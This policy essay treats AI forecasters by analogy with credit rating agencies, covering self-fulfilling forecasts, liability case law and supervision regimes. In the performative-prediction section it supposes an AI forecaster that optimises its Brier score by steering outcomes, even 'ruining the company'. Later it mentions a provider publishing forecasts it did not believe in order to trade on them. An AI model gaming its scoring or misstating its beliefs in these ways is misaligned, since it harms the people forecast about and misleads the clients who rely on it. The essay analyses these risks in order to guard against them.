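A shock of the same size is less dangerous for a rich country, which usually borrows in its own currency and can rely on its central bank to buy its bonds. Zambia, Ghana and Ethiopia all defaulted between 2020 and 2023 and no advanced economy did, which also supports the agencies. UN DESA suspects the agencies of treating rich countries leniently because those countries' regulators can hurt them, and noted that no agency had downgraded the United States since S&P did in 2011. Fitch downgraded it in 2023 and Moody's in 2025, which weakens that argument.

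UN DESA called the earlier evidence of bias inconclusive and said its own count "might support" the charge. The evidence that ratings exaggerate the economic cycle is stronger. UN DESA cites a study of 27 African countries from 2007 to 2014 in which Fitch and Moody's were more likely to upgrade in booms and downgrade in recessions, though the results for S&P were unclear.

Bias is especially hard to detect when a forecast is self-fulfilling. If an agency rates a country too low, the country pays more to borrow and becomes more likely to default. A default then makes the low rating look accurate.

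### What feedback does to a forecaster's record

Suppose a borrower has a 5% chance of default if nobody publishes a forecast, and every percentage point in a published forecast adds 0.6 points to that chance. A published forecast of 5% raises the risk to 8%, and a revised forecast of 8% raises it to 9.8%. The only forecast that matches the risk it produces is 12.5%, because 5% + 0.6 × 12.5% = 12.5%.

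| Published forecast | Resulting chance of default | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.050 |
| 5% | 8% | 0.075 |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.109 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.142 |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster therefore publishes two and a half times the original risk, and its own forecast causes 60% of the defaults. The Brier score, which normally rewards honest forecasts, also fails here, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by publishing 0% while knowing that the risk is higher.

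An AI forecaster that updates every day could raise its forecast towards 12.5% without any outside news or anyone making a mistake. It would publish 5%, read reports that lenders had become nervous, treat them as new evidence and publish 8%.

When lenders react sharply to a forecast, more than one forecast can be calibrated. Suppose a company's chance of default is 5% if the published forecast is below 20%, because lenders renew their loans, and 60% otherwise, because they don't. Forecasts of 5% and 60% would then both be calibrated. The forecaster can't use calibration to choose between them, although the company will probably survive if the forecast is 5% and go bankrupt if it is 60%. Manso's model of rating triggers has the same structure.

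Publishing 5% gives the better expected Brier score here, 0.048 against 0.24, but only because the healthy outcome is more predictable. If lenders' refusal raised the probability of default to 99%, the forecaster would get its best expected score, about 0.01, by publishing 99% and ruining the company.

When a forecast is self-defeating, there may be no accurate number to publish. Suppose a food shortage has a 60% chance if the government does nothing, but the government acts on any forecast of 20% or more, which cuts the chance to 5%. Any forecast below 20% is then too low, and any forecast of 20% or more is too high. A forecaster who publishes 60% may prevent the shortage but get a reputation for false alarms.

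Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020. As Fybish and Susnjak explain it, ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. Performative prediction instead measures a model's error on the data that appear after people have reacted to it. The performative risk of a model with settings *θ* is its expected loss over *D*(*θ*), the distribution of outcomes once the model is in use. In the table, the performative risk is the expected Brier score, and minimising it can mean steering people towards whatever is easiest to predict.

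Fybish and Susnjak describe two responses to the problem and a philosopher's objections to both. A forecaster can model people's reactions and correct for them, but this gives up any good the reactions might do. Or it can use the forecast to bring about a better outcome, but this lets the forecaster's values shape the number and undermines trust in it. A forecaster choosing between 5% and 60% has to make some judgment of this kind.

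### When market odds change events

These calculations rest on an assumption about how strongly people react. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) uses prediction markets to examine when people react at all. Nechepurenko expects the strongest effects when the odds are public, changes in them last, people consider the source credible, and they are trying to act together under uncertainty. Donors, party officials and journalists respond more than voters.

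He combines three measurements of a price move into one index: how well it lasts, how one-sided the trading is, and how widely the positions are spread among traders. On Polymarket, the price of a Trump victory rose by 11 percentage points both after the debate with Joe Biden in June 2024 and after the attempt on Trump's life in July. Four hours later, only 2 points of the first rise remained, while the second had lasted in full. The index is about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the shooting, so he predicts that the first rise would have little effect on donors and officials and the second a strong effect.

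Nobody has tested those predictions against what donors did. The debate is a difficult case for them, because it led to the largest change in the behaviour of party elites that year, and Biden withdrew within a month. The market odds of his withdrawal had jumped from about 19% to 50% in a day, but party officials had also watched the debate. Nechepurenko admits that the size of the effect is an open question. His examples of confident odds that may have caused their own failure, such as the 75% chance that betting markets gave Britain of staying in the European Union on the day of the 2016 referendum, may equally have been ordinary misses.

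His most useful finding for AI forecasts is that a forecast can become influential before it is reliable. Polymarket's odds attracted the most attention in the summer of 2024, when small trades could still move them a lot. A comparison he cites found that 67% of Polymarket's markets in that election cycle beat chance, against 93% for PredictIt, a much smaller rival. AI forecasters meet fewer of his conditions for now, because most of their answers are private and no single provider's number is the standard.

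### A treaty at 1%

In July 2026, FutureSearch's AI forecast gave a 1% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, and Preseen's gave 2.2%. People working for a treaty need donors, staff and politicians who think it could happen. If these supporters believe the forecasts and withdraw, the chance falls further.

Alexander, who supports the campaign, disregarded the forecasts. He points out on Astral Codex Ten that AI experts have previously beaten superforecasters at predicting AI's progress. But one committed supporter's reaction is poor evidence of how donors with many other causes to choose from would respond. A low forecast could also attract people who like neglected causes.

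A donor most needs to know how much a donation would change the treaty's chances, and the published forecast doesn't show this. Suppose the treaty has a 0.5% chance if the campaign stays small and a 3% chance if it receives a large donation, and the forecaster thinks the donation has a 20% chance of arriving. The forecast is then 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%, even though the donation would make the treaty six times as likely. The forecast would also be 1% if the treaty had a 1% chance with or without the donation, in which case the money would be wasted. A donor who reads 1% as hopeless may be right in the second case but badly wrong in the first. Nobody could discover the mistake afterwards, because the treaty would probably fail either way.

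Forecasts conditional on action help with this. The provider can publish two forecasts, 0.5% without the donation and 3% with it. For the company whose lenders might leave, the two forecasts can be 5% if the lenders renew their loans and 60% if they refuse, which gives the lenders a reason to talk to one another.

Conditional forecasts can mislead donors when something else causes both the donation and the outcome. A serious AI accident, for example, might frighten people into making a large donation and also make governments keener on a treaty. The chance of a treaty given a donation could then be high even if the money achieved little. Donors need the causal figure, meaning the chance of a treaty if someone made the donation and nothing else changed. Alexander makes the same point about choosing presidential candidates, and FutureSearch added causal forecasts after reading a draft of his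 essay. But a donation is either made or not, so nobody can score the forecast for the case that didn't happen, and AI systems were weaker at conditional questions when researchers last tested them. A provider's good record on ordinary questions is therefore only modest evidence that its conditional and causal forecasts are reliable.

### Is silence any better?

Providers could withhold forecasts that might cause harm. In *From Prediction to Foresight*, Pérez-Ortiz (2024) warns that AI forecasts may become self-fulfilling in policymaking, and wants officials to explore several possible futures instead of relying on one prediction. That is sensible advice for a ministry, but her position paper does not measure the risk.

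Suppressing such forecasts would usually be worse than publishing them. Anyone can buy a forecast for a few dollars, so withholding the public version would leave hedge funds better informed than small investors. Borrowers in trouble would also claim that their bad forecasts were self-fulfilling. In 2011 the European Commission considered letting regulators suspend the ratings of countries in rescue programmes, then dropped the idea. Investors would probably have treated a suspension as a downgrade. Self-defeating forecasts are often the most valuable, because people act on the warning and prevent the outcome. Alexander calls AI forecasting "a straight win", and for most questions he is probably right.

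The arguments against suppressing a forecast don't justify publishing it as a bare number. When an AI forecast provider publishes a forecast about a named borrower, bank or campaign that depends on other people's support, it should give the chance of the outcome both with and without that support, and state which reaction its main figure assumes. The case for this rule is moderate. It adds little work and gives readers the figures they need, but only one figure in each pair can ever be checked, and a frightened lender may look only at the worse one.

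Providers that make many similar forecasts can also measure the feedback. Suppose a provider covers 1,000 small borrowers like the one in the table. It publishes its 12.5% forecast for a random half and withholds the rest for a year. It should see about 62 defaults in the published half and 25 in the other, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The experiment would raise the risk of default for borrowers in the published half, but a provider that publishes every forecast already does this to all of them.

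## Liability: opinion, advice or product

A company that cannot renew its loans after a provider publishes a high forecast of its default risk may want to sue the provider. A lender that lost money because a forecast was too low may also want to sue. What either would have to prove depends on whether the court treats the forecast as an opinion, advice or a product.

| Legal character | What the claimant has to prove |
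|---|---|
| Opinion on a matter of public concern (United States) | The forecaster knew the forecast was false, or recklessly ignored whether it was true |
| Advice, or information from an expert | The forecaster owed the claimant a duty of care and had no reasonable basis for the forecast, and the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money |
| Product | The product was defective, and the defect injured someone or damaged property; the claimant need not prove carelessness |

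Product liability requires the least proof, but it rarely covers the usual damage from a bad forecast. That damage is pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or property damage, and many legal systems compensate it only in narrow cases. The New York judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the classic reason for this limit in 1931, when a lender sued an accounting firm over a careless audit. He did not want to expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". An AI forecast can reach far more people than an audit report could in 1931.

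### Ratings as protected speech

Rating agencies have usually defended themselves as publishers of opinions. De Bruyne (2016), in *Liability of credit rating agencies*, reports that the agencies consider themselves part of the financial press and their ratings the "world's shortest editorials". If an American court agrees, it can apply a rule that the Supreme Court made for newspapers in 1964. The claimant then has to show not just carelessness but "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

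The defence works best for ratings of well-known companies. In the lawsuits over Enron, a federal court in Texas applied the malice test because the creditworthiness of such a large company concerned the public. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected the software company Compuware's claim against Moody's, holding that the rating was a prediction with no factual content that anyone could prove false.

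The protection weakens when a statement reaches only a few people. In 1985 the Supreme Court refused it to Dun & Bradstreet, a credit bureau that had wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt. The subscribers had agreed not to pass the report on, so the public had little interest in it.

In 2009 the federal judge Shira Scheindlin drew the same line for credit ratings. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co*, the bank and King County in Washington State sued over their losses on Cheyne Finance, a structured investment vehicle. Such a vehicle borrows short-term from investors, buys longer-term assets such as mortgage securities, and earns the difference in interest. S&P and Moody's had given Cheyne's senior notes their top grades. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings*, Scheindlin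 held that the usual protection did not cover ratings given only to a select group of investors.

The investors alleged fraud, so they had to show that the agencies did not believe their own ratings. Partnoy, who worked on the case for the investors, quotes an S&P analyst who had trouble explaining the numbers because "there is no science behind it". A Moody's analyst wrote that no actual data supported the model's assumptions. In 2012 Scheindlin found enough evidence for a jury to infer that the agencies did not believe the ratings, and the parties settled the next year for a reported $225 million.

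Few investors got that far. Robbins Geller, the law firm that represented the claimants, quotes a Reuters report that more than three dozen other cases over mortgage securities had failed at the preliminary stage. The agencies also objected to the concept of a select group. In *Ratings Agencies Motion for Reconsideration* (2012), filed in a parallel case, they called it "fluid and indeterminate" because it could include thousands of institutions. That description is fair for the market for private securities, but a court can define a large group precisely if the law limits who may buy.

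If US courts applied the distinction between public and private ratings to AI forecasts, a provider would have little protection from liability for a forecast it gave privately to one client, but a great deal if it published the same forecast to everyone, even though the published forecast could do much more harm. This would give providers a reason to publish, which would at least leave a record that others can check.

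### CalPERS and the price of a secret portfolio

The California pension fund CalPERS sued the agencies over about $1.3 billion of notes from Cheyne and two other SIVs, which its outside managers had bought in 2006 and early 2007. The fund alleged carelessness, not fraud, and put its losses at hundreds of millions of dollars and perhaps more than $1 billion. In 2010 the trial judge refused to treat the ratings as speech on a public issue and called them an "economic activity designed for a limited target", according to Daily Journal's *Anti-SLAPP Happy* (2011). The agencies then asked him to strike out the claim under a California law against suits that punish free speech, and appealed when he refused.

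The California Court of Appeal gave the most detailed account of what a claimant must prove in *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc.* (2014). To establish negligent misrepresentation in California, a claimant must show that the defendant misstated a past or existing fact, had no reasonable grounds for believing the statement was true, and intended the claimant to rely on it. The claimant must also have justifiably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

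The claim should have failed on the first part, since a prediction is normally not a statement of fact. But the court applied an exception for experts with knowledge that others lack. The agencies had helped design the SIVs, knew what the SIVs held when investors did not, and charged yearly fees for checking that the ratings were still right. On that evidence, a rating also described the SIV's present condition.

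On the second part, CalPERS relied on Ann Rutledge, who had formerly rated securities at Moody's. The agencies had foreseen that an SIV might become unable to borrow, and assumed it would then sell assets to repay investors. Rutledge found no basis for that assumption, because 28 SIVs with hundreds of billions of dollars of similar assets would have had to sell in the same panic. The agencies had again treated failures that were likely to happen together as if they were independent.

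For the third part, California limits the duty to people whom the expert meant to influence in a specific kind of transaction. It is not enough that the expert knew others might read the opinion. CalPERS met this test because the sales documents featured the ratings prominently and only large, qualified investors could legally buy the notes.

CalPERS did not know about the purchases when its managers made them, but it could still show that it had relied on the ratings. Its guidelines let the managers buy such notes only with a minimum rating, and a compliance officer had checked the rating before each trade. A rule that makes people follow a forecast mechanically therefore also makes it easier for them to sue the forecaster.

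The agencies had warned readers not to rely on ratings when making investment decisions. The court held that such disclaimers defeat a claim only if the investor's trust in the ratings was "preposterous and irrational". It also cited Moody's chief executive, who had told Congress that investors in structured finance lacked the information to form their own views.

The ruling in the CalPERS suit established only that the claim was strong enough to continue. It left the free speech question open because the agencies had posted some of the ratings publicly. S&P settled for $125 million in 2015, and Moody's settled for $130 million in March 2016, almost seven years after CalPERS sued.

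### The Rembrandt notes

Australian courts decided such a case after a full trial. The Rembrandt notes were constant proportion debt obligations, the same kind of security that Moody's overrated because of its coding error. The Dutch bank ABN Amro designed them, S&P rated them AAA, and Local Government Financial Services sold them to councils in New South Wales. Greenacre and O'Connor, in *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency*, report that 13 councils bought the notes from November 2006 and that the notes' value fell below 10% of the purchase price.

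The judge, Jagot (2012), accepted evidence that the notes were "grotesquely complicated", but S&P's mistake was easier to understand. The notes were more likely to fail if the price of insurance against company defaults moved sharply, so the rating depended on an estimate of how much that price varied. S&P used ABN Amro's figure of 15%, when it could easily have calculated the figure itself and got about 28%.

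Jagot asked whether S&P had reasonable grounds for its AAA rating, not which rating would have been correct. She found that S&P had made mistakes no reasonably careful agency would have made. Under her test, a careful agency would not be liable even if the notes it rated failed.

S&P argued that a duty to investors would expose it to claims from an unlimited number of people, which was Cardozo's worry. Jagot answered that the issue was worth A$40 million and the minimum purchase was A$500,000, so there could be no more than 80 first buyers. S&P also knew the size of the issue when it took the job. She rejected the disclaimers too, because agencies are paid for ratings so that investors will use them.

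Three appeal judges unanimously upheld the ruling in June 2014, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014). The Monash Law E-Briefing (2014) describes the case as the first in which a court found a rating agency liable to investors with whom it had no contract. Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment* reports that the councils received about A$15.8 million and the reseller about A$16 million. More claims against S&P followed, and in one of them the judge, Rares (2016), ordered S&P's chief executive to review the files personally and state whether the company still disputed the earlier findings.

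The duty depended on the councils' inability to check the rating themselves. CMS's *Financial lines* concludes that sophisticated investors, or buyers of simpler products, would find the duty much harder to establish. So would many users of AI forecasts, who can check a forecast by running a rival system for a few dollars. A provider would have a weaker argument against the duty if its forecast used confidential documents that no rival could see.

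### The settlements of 2015 and 2017

The largest payments went to governments. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the US Department of Justice and the states that had sued alongside it. The federal claim focused on S&P's promises that its ratings were independent and objective, and was brought under a 1989 law that lets the government seek civil penalties for frauds that affect banks. S&P argued that such general statements were only "puffery", sales talk that nobody would rely on, but in 2013 the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground.

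S&P did not admit breaking the law, but it had to withdraw its claim that the government had sued in retaliation for its 2011 downgrade of the United States. Moody's settled similar claims for $864 million in January 2017, before the government had filed a complaint.

A settlement is weak evidence of what a court would have decided, but the government got further by challenging S&P's statements about its own conduct than most investors did by challenging its ratings. A forecaster's claim that its forecasts are independent is a statement of present fact, which a court can test against emails and fee records.

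### Three attempts to make the agencies liable

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lowered one barrier for investors who sue rating agencies for securities fraud. Previously, their complaint had to set out facts strongly suggesting that the agency meant to deceive them or was reckless about the truth. Now it can instead set out facts strongly suggesting that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security or to get independent confirmation of the facts it used. Investors can therefore base their complaint on how the agency did its work, without having to show that it doubted its rating.

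The change has had little visible effect. Partnoy found no major new lawsuit against the big agencies by early 2017. Bradshaw (2021), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, blames the recklessness requirement and would replace it with an ordinary negligence standard. Investors also had fewer losses to sue over, because credit markets recovered after 2010.

Congress's second attempt concerned prospectuses, the documents that companies must give investors when they sell securities to the public. Accountants and other experts who consent to being quoted in one are liable for a false statement unless they can prove they investigated reasonably. Since the early 1980s, the SEC's Rule 436(g) had exempted recognised rating agencies. Dodd-Frank repealed the exemption in July 2010, and the agencies responded by refusing to let prospectuses quote their ratings.

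This stopped new sales of some bonds, because SEC rules required the prospectus for many asset-backed securities to state the rating. On 22 July, the day after the act became law, the SEC told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out. The permission was due to expire after six months, but the SEC extended it indefinitely, so the agencies kept selling ratings without the new liability.

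Even agencies with confidence in their ratings would have had reason to fear liability, though Bradshaw suggests otherwise. Suppose an agency earns $500,000 for rating a $1 billion bond issue, and there is a 1% chance that investors will sue and recover a tenth of their money. The expected cost is $1 million, twice the fee, and even a careful agency can lose a case that a court decides with hindsight. Partnoy's complaint that the SEC overrode Congress is stronger, but the SEC had few good options because its own rules still made the ratings necessary. A regulator that wants forecasters to accept liability should first make sure that the market can operate without them.

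The European Union created a right to sue in Article 35a of its regulation on rating agencies, which took effect in June 2013. An investor has to show four things:

- The agency broke one of the rules listed in an annex to the regulation, such as those on conflicts of interest.
- It did so intentionally or with gross negligence.
- The breach affected the rating.
- The investor reasonably relied on the rating and lost money because of it.

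Borrowers can also sue. The article restricts advance disclaimers. An investor who suspects that a conflict of interest changed a rating still has to prove it, though judges must take into account that the agency holds most of the evidence. The article leaves terms such as "gross negligence" and "reasonably relied" to national law, so the same claim could succeed in one country and fail in another. No court appears to have awarded damages under it in more than 13 years.

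Liability can also make forecasts worse. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared ratings of company bonds before and after the act. Afterward, the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning junk ratings for companies that did not default within a year, and investors learned less from their downgrades. These changes were larger in industries where Fitch had a smaller market share, which the researchers attribute to S&P and Moody's having more reputation to protect there.

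The study cannot fully separate the effect of the new law from other effects of the crisis, such as public anger at the agencies. It also covers company ratings, which had stayed fairly reliable. But its result is consistent with agencies fearing blame for a missed default more than for a false alarm, which raises a healthy company's borrowing costs.

### AI output in court

No court appears to have ruled on losses from an AI forecast, so the closest cases concern chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a boy who killed himself after long conversations with one of its characters. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She let product liability claims proceed over the app's design, but not over the ideas in the conversations. The parties later agreed to settle.

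That division would be hard to apply to an AI forecaster. If its search tool opens the wrong company's accounts, the error looks like a design defect, but the probability it then produces looks like content. American courts have long struggled to draw the same line. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after trusting a published guide to wild mushrooms. Other courts have treated faulty aeronautical charts as products, because pilots use them like instruments. A forecast that a bank feeds directly into a lending program resembles an aeronautical chart more than a mushroom guide.

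In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for careless advice from its chatbot and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages to a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the same month a German court in Kiel held a business information service responsible for a false, automatically generated notice that a company was about to be struck off for lack of assets. Both cases involved facts that somebody could look up, whereas a client who sues over a forecast would have to show that the provider had no reasonable basis for it, as the councils did against S&P.

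The US Investment Advisers Act generally treats anyone paid to advise others about securities as an investment adviser, but it excludes publishers of genuine financial publications with a general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to a newsletter because its advice was impersonal. A public web page of default forecasts could probably qualify for the exclusion, but an AI forecaster that answers questions about a client's own portfolio probably could not. Forecasts of elections or storms usually fall outside the act.

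Even an adviser's clients have limited rights under the act. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that they can cancel the contract and recover what they paid, but cannot sue under the act for their investment losses. A client who lost $100 million on an $8 forecast could therefore recover only the $8 under the act. A claim for the loss itself would need another basis, such as fraud or negligence.

Disclaimers protect a company better against its customers than against third parties. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the English case that first recognised liability for careless statements, an advertising agency lost about £17,000 after a bank vouched for one of the agency's clients. The bank was not liable because it had given the reference "without responsibility". AI providers can limit damages in their contracts, and courts usually enforce such limits between businesses unless there was fraud.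 Warnings can also help against people who are not customers. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over an accusation that ChatGPT had invented, partly because OpenAI warns users about errors. Such warnings are a weaker defence for a company that charges for accuracy.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, including cloud-based AI systems. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property not used solely for work, or loss of personal data. According to the directive's preamble, pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself, and information is not a product. Neither a bank nor a private saver could therefore use the directive to recover money lost on a forecast. A householder might be able to claim for flood damage if faulty forecasting software in a warning system left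 a home unprotected. The European Commission had also proposed making negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Why providers should not pay for outcomes

The simplest rule would make a provider pay whenever a client loses money on an event that the provider called unlikely. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a supplier a 10% chance of failing, and a client signs the contract anyway and would lose $100 million if the supplier fails. Even if 10% is exactly right, the provider's expected bill is 10% × $100 million = $10 million. At about $8 per forecast, the price that Astral Codex Ten paid, the provider would have to sell about 1.25 million forecasts to cover that bill.

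A provider could charge $10 million, but it would then be selling insurance, which an insurer with enough capital could do better. It could also raise its forecasts to avoid liability. Suppose it is liable only if it gave the event less than a 20% chance. If it believes the chance is 10%, an honest forecast would cost it $10 million on average, and a forecast of 20% would cost it nothing. Clients would get a 20% forecast for most events with a smaller chance, which is a more extreme version of the caution that Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found. If borrowers could also sue over forecasts that were too high, providers would probably stop issuing forecasts about anyone in difficulty.

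A penalty based on the Brier score would avoid this distortion, because an honest forecast gets the best expected score. But it would not compensate the client, so it suits a contract between forecaster and client better than a court award.

### Carelessness, hidden conflicts and uncorrected errors

A provider should instead pay for its own failures. The table assumes that the event still has a 10% chance of happening, that the client loses $100 million if it does, and that the client would have withdrawn if the provider had done its job. The failure rates are only illustrative.

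| The provider pays if the event happens and | Assumed frequency of the failure | Expected cost per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else is required | – | $10 million |
| it had been careless | 1 forecast in 10,000 | $1,000 |
| it had left a known error uncorrected | 1 forecast in 1 million | $10 |

Liability for carelessness follows the Australian approach. A provider would be careless if it used the wrong company's accounts, or if it sold ten-year default forecasts without checking whether its system was good at them. Clients could prove the effect of such mistakes more easily than CalPERS could. If the provider keeps its logs and the version of the system, an expert can rerun the question with the right documents and see whether the mistake changed the forecast, for example from 10% to 2%.

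Even a very careful provider cannot cover a $100 million decision for $8 when the cover costs $1,000. Courier companies solve a similar problem by charging more for parcels with a declared value. A client could likewise state how much money depends on the forecast and pay for cover up to that amount, and $1,000 is a small cost for a $100 million contract. This would also fit the Californian rule, which limits liability to transactions that the expert knew enough about to judge the risk. Clients who declare nothing could recover only their fee.

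Insurance would only partly solve the problem, because one fault can cause errors in many AI forecasts. If a fault affected 1,000 clients like this one, about 100 of the events would happen and the bill would be $10 billion. Few providers could pay that, so any cover would need a limit for each fault as well as for each client. The case for liability for carelessness is good, but it depends on such limits.

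The case is stronger for undisclosed conflicts of interest, because the client does not have to show that the forecast was wrong. In the earlier example, a provider made 20 cents a contract by publishing a forecast that it did not believe. Repaying the 20 cents would not deter it if it expected to escape detection. If a provider is caught on one such trade in four, it has to pay at least four times the profit before the trade stops being worthwhile. A provider that discloses its positions and follows the trading rules would pay nothing. The main difficulty is detection, because the forecast does not reveal the provider's private trades.

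The case for liability is strongest for uncorrected errors. A provider that misses the deadline for warning clients should pay for losses on decisions they make afterwards and would not have made with the correct forecast. Clients would mostly have to prove dates, which is easier than proving a state of mind. Anyone who bought Moody's misrated notes in the months after it fixed the faulty code would have had such a claim. The provider can also end its exposure at almost no cost by emailing its clients.

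On its own, this rule would reward providers for not looking for errors, so providers should be liable for carelessness too. The rule should also protect the people and companies a forecast describes. For example, a borrower might show a provider that a published forecast about it used another company's accounts. The borrower has no contract with the provider and cannot make lenders ignore the forecast. If the provider leaves the forecast up after the deadline, it should owe the borrower the extra interest the borrower pays from then on because of the mistake.

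## Supervision: registration, disclosure and inspection

A borrower can claim that extra interest only if it finds out about the mistake, and a court usually sees a forecaster's records only after someone has lost money and sued. A supervisor can inspect every provider's records each year, even if no one has complained. The United States and the European Union both introduced this kind of inspection for rating agencies after the financial crisis.

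### The American regime

For three decades the SEC recognised agencies without defining how one could qualify, which Bradshaw sums up as "we know it when we see it". Congress replaced this approach with a registration system in 2006. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, which examines every registered agency at least once a year. Ten agencies were registered at the end of 2024.

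Registration is voluntary, but only a registered agency can call itself nationally recognised, a status that some rules and contracts still require. An applicant needs enough money and managers to follow its own methods, and normally has to submit statements from at least ten large investors that have used its ratings for three years. Once registered, it must publish its methods and any significant error in them, performance statistics for its ratings, and the history of individual ratings. With each rating, it must describe the data it used and how much the rating depends on its assumptions. For a private rating, only the people who receive the rating get these details.

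The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC (2025) therefore warns that registration is not a "seal of approval" and that users must judge the quality of ratings themselves. An agency could have passed inspection while strictly following a mortgage model that assumed steadily rising house prices.

Examiners found faults at eight of the ten agencies in the examinations that ended in September 2024. At one of the three large agencies, an analyst voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. Another left a significant number of ratings out of its published history for several years. The third had no adequate procedure for promptly announcing a significant error in its methods. In 2007, Moody's kept quiet about a coding error that such an announcement would have disclosed to investors.

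The faults at smaller agencies were at least as serious. For about five years, one failed to apply all its relevant methods to a borrower, although several committees reviewed the rating in that time. At another, a senior employee with a sales role told an analyst that numerous ratings needed action, and a committee met early to act on them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings.

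The SEC doesn't name the agency responsible for each failing. Partnoy argues that this protects wrongdoers' reputations, and that the SEC has imposed little discipline. According to Carrier Management (2013), the 2013 examinations found that one large and five smaller agencies did not follow their own methods, and that all the large ones kept inadequate records. But anonymity may make agencies more willing to report their own mistakes. The large agency whose analyst owned the securities reported itself, as did the agency with the five-year error.

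Formal cases do name the agency. In September 2024 the SEC penalised six agencies a total of about $49 million for failing to keep electronic messages about ratings. Moody's and S&P each paid $20 million, between two and three days of ratings revenue for either firm. S&P received a tougher penalty in January 2015 over its ratings of commercial mortgage securities. It paid $77 million to the SEC and two states and accepted a one-year ban from rating the most common type of these securities, during which rivals could take that business.

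### Direct supervision in Europe

Credit rating agencies based in the European Union must register with the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). ESMA has supervised them directly since 2011, although national regulators supervise most other financial firms. It can fine an agency, suspend the regulatory use of its ratings or withdraw its registration. It can impose fines only for negligent or intentional breaches, and a fine normally cannot exceed 20% of the agency's annual revenue. ESMA may not interfere with the content of ratings, but EU law requires agencies to test their methods against past results.

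ESMA names the firms it fines. In July 2026 it fined Moody's German company €2.145 million for failing to give the regulator complete, accurate and up-to-date data (ESMA, 2026). Some fines for conflicts of interest have been larger, including €5.1 million for Fitch in 2019 and €3.7 million for five Moody's companies in 2021. The Moody's breaches included issuing new ratings of businesses in which a Moody's shareholder held more than 10% or sat on the board (Pakistan Today, *EU fines Moody’s 3.7m euros over conflicts of interest*). The German agency Scope paid almost €2.2 million over similar conflicts (FX News Group, *ESMA imposes €2.2M fine on Scope Ratings for breaches of conflict*).

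Other fines concerned publication. S&P paid €1.11 million for releasing ratings before the borrowers had announced the securities (Risk & Compliance, *ESMA fines S&P €1.11 million for failures related to the premature release*). Moody's paid €1.24 million for 19 ratings whose method it had not published (WatersTechnology, *ESMA Fines Moody’s €1.24M for Credit Ratings Breaches*). Moody's ratings business earned about $8 million a day in 2023, so most of these fines equal a few hours of its revenue. Publicity and the threat of losing registration probably matter more.

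Since 2013 the EU has also required agencies to schedule many sovereign ratings in advance. Each December an agency must publish a calendar for the following year, with at most three dates per country for ratings that the government did not request. The dates must be Fridays, and the agency must release the ratings while European markets are closed, which gives investors a weekend to read the reasons before they trade. An agency can depart from the calendar if it explains why. S&P did this on 17 October 2025, when it downgraded France six weeks before the next scheduled date.

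### Did registration protect the incumbents?

The three largest agencies still dominate, but their share depends on the market:

| | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings from US-registered agencies, end of 2023 | 50.0% | 31.7% | 12.5% | 94.2% |
| The same, without government securities | 32.8% | 25.8% | 20.0% | 78.6% |
| The same, asset-backed securities only | 20.2% | 27.5% | 19.5% | 67.2% |
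| Revenue in Britain, 2024 | 34.9% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 91.6% |

The American figures come from the SEC and the British ones from the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*. In the European Union, Moody's had 29.63% of the market in 2025, according to ESMA.

The evidence that official recognition protected incumbents is strongest for the years before 2006, when the SEC admitted very few newcomers. After Congress opened registration, the three largest firms' share of American ratings fell only slowly, from 98.8% in 2007 to 94.2% in 2023. Compliance is also a greater burden for small firms such as Egan-Jones, which has 20 analysts, while Moody's and S&P each have more than 1,600. The SEC accepts that the Dodd-Frank rules may create barriers to entry.

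The ban on rating a client that supplies 10% of revenue has the same effect. S&P would reach that limit only with a client that paid about $330 million a year, but a single large order can put a small agency over it. In March 2026 the SEC refused Egan-Jones a temporary exemption after a client asked for an unusually large number of ratings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). KBRA had received such an exemption earlier.

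Newcomers have done well in markets where investors were less attached to the established agencies. In 2023 KBRA rated every American conduit deal, a security backed by many separate commercial mortgages. In the first half of 2024 DBRS rated 94% of student loan securities by value. The remaining barriers are largely private rules. Many investment mandates name S&P, Moody's and Fitch, and some bond indices accept only bonds rated by specified agencies, so funds that track those indices have no reason to buy other bonds.

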